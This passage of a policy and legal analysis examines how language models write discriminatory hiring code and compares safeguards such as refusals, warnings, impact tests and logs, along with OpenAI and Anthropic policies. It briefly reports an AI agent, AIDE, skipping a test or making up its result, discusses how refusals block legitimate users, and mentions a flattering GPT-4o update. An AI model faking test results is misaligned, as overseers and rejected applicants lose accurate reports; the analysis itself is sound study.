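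The researchers graded the summaries with ROUGE, a common score for how much of a reference text a summary reproduces. Llama-2-7B scored slightly better than Gemma-2-2B, and no model's average differed by more than 0.02 between groups. A company could therefore have chosen Llama and claimed that no less discriminatory alternative existed. But after reading Llama's summaries, the simulated manager interviewed white candidates at a 5 per cent higher rate than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma, the largest difference between groups was under 2 per cent.

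For example, Qwen-2 summarized the same résumé under two names. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 on ROUGE and the one for "John Harris" scored only 0.33. But Harris's summary was longer and more positive, and only Harris got an interview. When Llama summarized résumés without names, the manager's choices became much less biased, even though the manager still saw the names.

The manager was a simulation and the models are old, so the size of the difference means little. The measurement problem still applies to code. A ranking function can run without errors and do exactly what the user requested while screening out women, so a high score for code quality is no more evidence of fairness than a high ROUGE score. Decision code is easier to check than a summary because its output shows who passed, so anyone with the applicants' details can compare selection rates directly, as a court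 would.

Zollo and colleagues also tested *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. They had seven models each write 1,000 questions meant to draw hostile remarks about women, and put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked the worst on all the questions combined, but the best on those that Mistral-7B wrote. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B seemed fairer than a smaller version when it answered a single question, but less fair in a longer conversation.

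Small changes to the request produced very different scores in tests by Chen and colleagues, so a developer that wanted a low figure for discriminatory code could pick a favorable wording. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several methods together and publishing the prompts and code. Both suggestions would work for tests of generated functions.

Equal selection rates may not be enough either. In October 2026 the research institute Ai2 released *FairStress*, a benchmark that reveals differences between demographic groups in how models defend and explain their decisions, even when the final choices appear fair. Such differences could matter to an employer that uses a model to write explanations to rejected applicants.

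### Liability for output, and agents that obey the law

In *Generative Discrimination* (2024), Philipp Hacker and colleagues argue that both developers and deployers should be liable for discriminatory output, and that European law should require testing for bias. They are mainly concerned with abusive content and with stereotypes, such as pictures of important people that nearly always show white men. These pictures may be harmless individually but harmful as a pattern. Similarly, a single generated function with a gap penalty looks like a reasonable guess, and only a large sample shows that the model keeps making it. Unlike a picture, which can demean people as soon as someone sees it, code does no harm until someone runs it.

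*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that companies design AI agents to obey the law even when the person giving instructions wants something else. The proposal is about agents that act, so it fits variant D best. It would also support a refusal in variant A, because a rule that marks down everyone over 50 for a sales job is plainly illegal.

It gives less guidance in variant C, where the model proposes a penalty for time out of work. Whether that penalty is lawful depends on evidence about the company's sales staff, which the agent does not have. If the agent avoided every criterion that might affect groups differently, it could hardly rank anyone. A more workable duty would be to hold applicants' rejections until somebody has tested the function.

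### Six safeguards, four variants

Six model-level safeguards come up repeatedly in these debates or follow from them. The table shows whether each would catch the discrimination in the recruiting office.

| Safeguard | A: employee asks for the trait | B: model adds the trait | C: model adds a proxy | D: AI agent runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Usually | No | No | Only if the employee asks for the trait |
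| Warning, or asking the purpose | If the employee is careless, not determined | If somebody reads it | If somebody reads it | Only if the agent waits for an answer |
| Leaving traits out by default | No, because the employee overrides it | Yes | No | Traits but not proxies |
| Supplying an impact test with the code | Yes, if the test covers age | Yes | Yes, with enough applicants | Yes, if the agent cannot skip it |
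| Logs and documentation | Afterward | Afterward | Afterward | Afterward |
| Enforced use policy | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

Refusals burden legitimate users more than other responses do. An auditor needs code that swaps men and women in the records, a medical researcher may need to treat them differently, and a lender may sometimes use age lawfully. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 people ask for code that treats men and women differently, and 50 of them want to screen people illegally. If a filter blocks 90 per cent of the illegal requests and 5 per cent of the others, it stops 45 illegal requests and about 48 legitimate ones. The same problem generally arises when most requests are legitimate.

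A developer can reduce these errors by having the model consider a request's stated purpose as well as whether it mentions a trait. For example, a request to mark down sales applicants over 50 does not look like an audit. The employee can still get around a refusal by asking instead for a penalty on early graduation dates. Refusing mainly protects a developer against claims that it knowingly helped someone discriminate. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care would also reward refusal.

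If the model asks what the code is for, an auditor can answer in one sentence. A dishonest recruiter can lie, but the lie stays in the chat log and would give a court that divides fault good reason to assign more of it to the recruiter. If the model warns the recruiter that a penalty for employment gaps may screen out women and the company never tests it, the company can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the risk. A clear warning would also count in the developer's favor under negligence and product liability law.

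But people stop reading warnings that accompany every answer, so a developer would need to reserve them for code that makes decisions about people. In variant D, there may be no one reading, so a question is more useful than a warning, provided the agent stops until a person replies.

### Removing the trait but keeping the proxy

Leaving protected traits out of the code by default deals with variant B with almost no downside. A user who needs a trait for an audit can ask for it. The employer avoids an obvious claim of disparate treatment, and the developer can answer the argument that a safer design was available. But people may then treat the code as fair.

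In the earlier example, 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women had been out of work for more than a year. Suppose a function gives everyone 70 points, adds five for men, deducts ten for a gap that long, and passes anyone with at least 65. Every man passes, including those with gaps, who score 65. Women with gaps score 60 and fail. The model developer then changes the default, and the new function has no bonus for men.

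| Function | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Applicants whose result depends on their sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for men and gap penalty | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 40 of 200 |
| Gap penalty only | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.78 | 0 of 200 |

The change rejects ten men who would have passed before and helps no women. Yet the trait-swapping check, which would have flagged 40 people before, now flags nobody. If the company also deletes the sex column from its spreadsheet, it sees only that 160 of 200 applicants passed. The 30 rejected women could have claimed disparate treatment under the old function, but under the new one they can claim only disparate impact, which federal agencies have stopped pursuing.

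With a trained predictor, deleting the trait can even create a proxy. Suppose past recruiters hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and paid no attention to employment gaps. As before, 10 of the men and 30 of the women had one. The recruiters would have hired about 5 of those men and 9 of those women, or 35 per cent of everyone with a gap, compared with 41 per cent of everyone without one. A predictor that knows each person's sex gives gaps no weight. If the company removes sex, the weight on gaps becomes

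*b*(gap) + *b*(sex) × *d* = 0 + (−0.20 × 0.31) ≈ −0.06

where *b*(gap) and *b*(sex) are the weights that gaps and being a woman had before, and *d* is how much larger the share of women is among people with gaps (75 per cent) than among people without (44 per cent). The predictor now marks people down by six percentage points for something that no recruiter ever held against them.

Removing sex still reduces the difference between men's and women's average scores here, from 20 percentage points to about one. But a real application contains many clues to the applicant's sex, including colleges, sports and former job titles, and together they can restore much of the difference. Anyone who reads the weights will find a modest penalty for time out of work, which looks sensible, and won't be able to tell from it that the penalty came from a preference for men.

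### Keeping the trait for the test

A model can avoid this problem by writing code that ignores the trait when it ranks people and uses it only to check the result:

```python
passed = rank(applicants.drop(columns=["sex"]))
rates = applicants.groupby("sex")["id"].apply(
    lambda ids: ids.isin(passed).mean())
```

The first line removes the sex column before ranking, and the rest calculates the share of each group that passed. In the example, the code would print 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women. Raman and colleagues recommend that organizations keep information about group membership in a separate process to protect people's privacy. The recruiting office could do this by having another department hold the sex column and run the last two lines.

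Only this one of the six safeguards is likely to catch variant C before anyone receives a rejection, and it blocks no legitimate work. The employer gains evidence of testing, which courts in California and Connecticut may take into account. The developer gains a good answer to a negligence claim, because having the model add a few lines of code is a precaution that takes very little effort.

The test cannot help an employer that has no record of applicants' sex or race, and it is not very informative for a job with 15 applicants. An AI agent might also skip the test or make up the result, as AIDE did in the skin cancer experiment. In variant D, separate software should therefore run the test and block the emails if the agent has not passed it.

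### Logs and documentation

Logs can show who chose the criterion, though they do not stop anyone from running a bad function. In variant A the log shows that the employee asked for an age rule, and in variant B it shows that the model added sex as a criterion without being asked. A court would need that information to divide fault sensibly among the user, the employer and the developer. Logs are therefore most valuable under the views that developers should share the fault or that regulation should rely on audits and records.

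Employers would benefit more from documentation they can read in advance. A developer could state, for example, that its model used sex in a certain share of ranking functions when the request included a sex column. A recruiter who read that would know to check the code for a line that uses sex.

Requests often contain applicants' names and work histories, so a developer that keeps every log for years creates a privacy risk for people who never used its service. The developer also has no logs from models that people download. The model could write a short record into the code file itself, giving the date, the model version, and each criterion with the reason for it. The employer would then have the record even if the employee deleted the chat.

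### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Developers already publish rules relevant to the four variants. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people include rejected applicants, although they never speak to the model.

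Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI kept its promise not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion", and the rules that nobody can override now put more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. Both points support refusing in variant A. OpenAI also wants its models to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, without replacing the user's judgment with their own. In variant C, that favors warning the user about the gap penalty over silently removing it.

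OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, which affects variant D. The 2025 version gave sending an email as an example of a hard-to-undo action that calls for extra care. An employee may now be able to tell an AI agent to send the rejections without stopping to check, though Mowshowitz reports that the change may make no practical difference.

Anthropic has written more detailed rules about hiring. Its *Usage Policy* forbids discriminatory practices based on protected attributes. It names eight, not including age, but the list is not exhaustive and the policy separately forbids breaking the law, so Variant A violates it. Anyone who uses Claude to screen, rank or reject job candidates must also have a qualified person review the recommendation, with authority to change it, and must tell the candidates that AI was involved. Anthropic previously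 applied such requirements only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

These requirements probably do not apply to variants A to C, because they cover recommendations the model makes about individuals. Anthropic excludes "applying a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" when the model exercises no judgment about the person. In the recruiting office, the function ranks the applicants and Claude never considers any of them. Even in variant D, the company could argue that the AI agent only applied a fixed formula, although the agent had just written that formula itself.

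Anthropic treats code that controls dangerous equipment more strictly, exempting it if a qualified person reviews it before it runs. If Anthropic applied the same condition to formulas that rank job applicants, it would cover all four variants, and an employer could meet it by having someone competent read and test thirty lines of Python.

Anthropic says it monitors for violations and may warn, slow, suspend or cut off a user. An account that emails hundreds of rejections is fairly easy to notice, but a single request for a ranking function looks like ordinary programming. Enforcement therefore works best in variant D. Suspension could also stop a small employer from using a tool that is fairer than its recruiters, so a warning that explains how to add human review seems a better first step.

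Colorado's exemption requires a use policy that bans consequential decisions, so a developer that permits screening under human review could have less protection than one with a ban it never enforces.

Anthropic also publishes a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic told Claude not to help businesses discriminate illegally against the users it talks to. When a recruiting office uses Claude, the job applicants are not the users, so they depend on more general guidance about fairness, the law and harm to third parties.

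Statements like these are only weak evidence of what the models do. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own specification prohibited that. GPT-5 Mini, another OpenAI model, used sensitive attributes in most of the predictors it wrote for Bui and colleagues. A model trained on broad principles about fairness may not connect them with a list of column names.

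### What a developer risks by looking

To enforce a policy or measure how often its model discriminates, a developer has to examine what the model writes, and an applicant's lawyer can later use what the developer finds. Whether the developer benefits from checking depends on how the law treats what it knew.

Suppose there is a probability *p* = 0.5 that a model often writes discriminatory hiring code. Looking costs *m* = $100,000, repairing a problem costs *f* = $400,000, and the applicants' losses would be *L* = $2 million. If the law holds a developer liable only for what it actually knew, a developer that never looks expects to pay nothing. One that looks and repairs what it finds expects to pay

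*m* + *p* × *f* = $100,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 = $300,000

Now suppose the law also covers what a developer should have known, and that a court would find it should have known half the time (*q* = 0.5). Not looking then has an expected cost of

*p* × *q* × *L* = 0.5 × 0.5 × $2 million = $500,000

Checking still costs $300,000, but it is now cheaper than not checking. Negligence law works this way, as does Mukherjee and Chang's framework, which treats the ability to foresee harm as evidence of fault. Colorado's exemption for component suppliers, however, depends on actual knowledge, as aiding and abetting claims often do.

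Colorado's exemption depends on what a company knew about how its component was used, not on whether it knew the component was biased. A developer can therefore test its own model without learning anything about its customers, but reading their logs carries more legal risk. Raman and colleagues want developers to do research and to disclose customer lists. The research is legally safer for them, because a list of employers that use a model for hiring would directly prove that the developer knew about that use.

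Anthropic says it studies discrimination as one of the societal impacts of its models. This statement helps show reasonable care if the company acts on what it learns. It would also make it hard for the company to argue that it never considered the risk.

Legislators could encourage developers to look for discrimination by protecting those that fix what they find. Texas already gives a defense to companies that discover their own violations through testing. In 2026, fourteen state attorneys general recommended in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that organizations collect data to keep their practices fair. Developers would have more reason to follow that advice if their states offered a similar defense. The defense should not cover a developer that finds a problem and leaves it in place, because a company could then gain immunity just by running a test.
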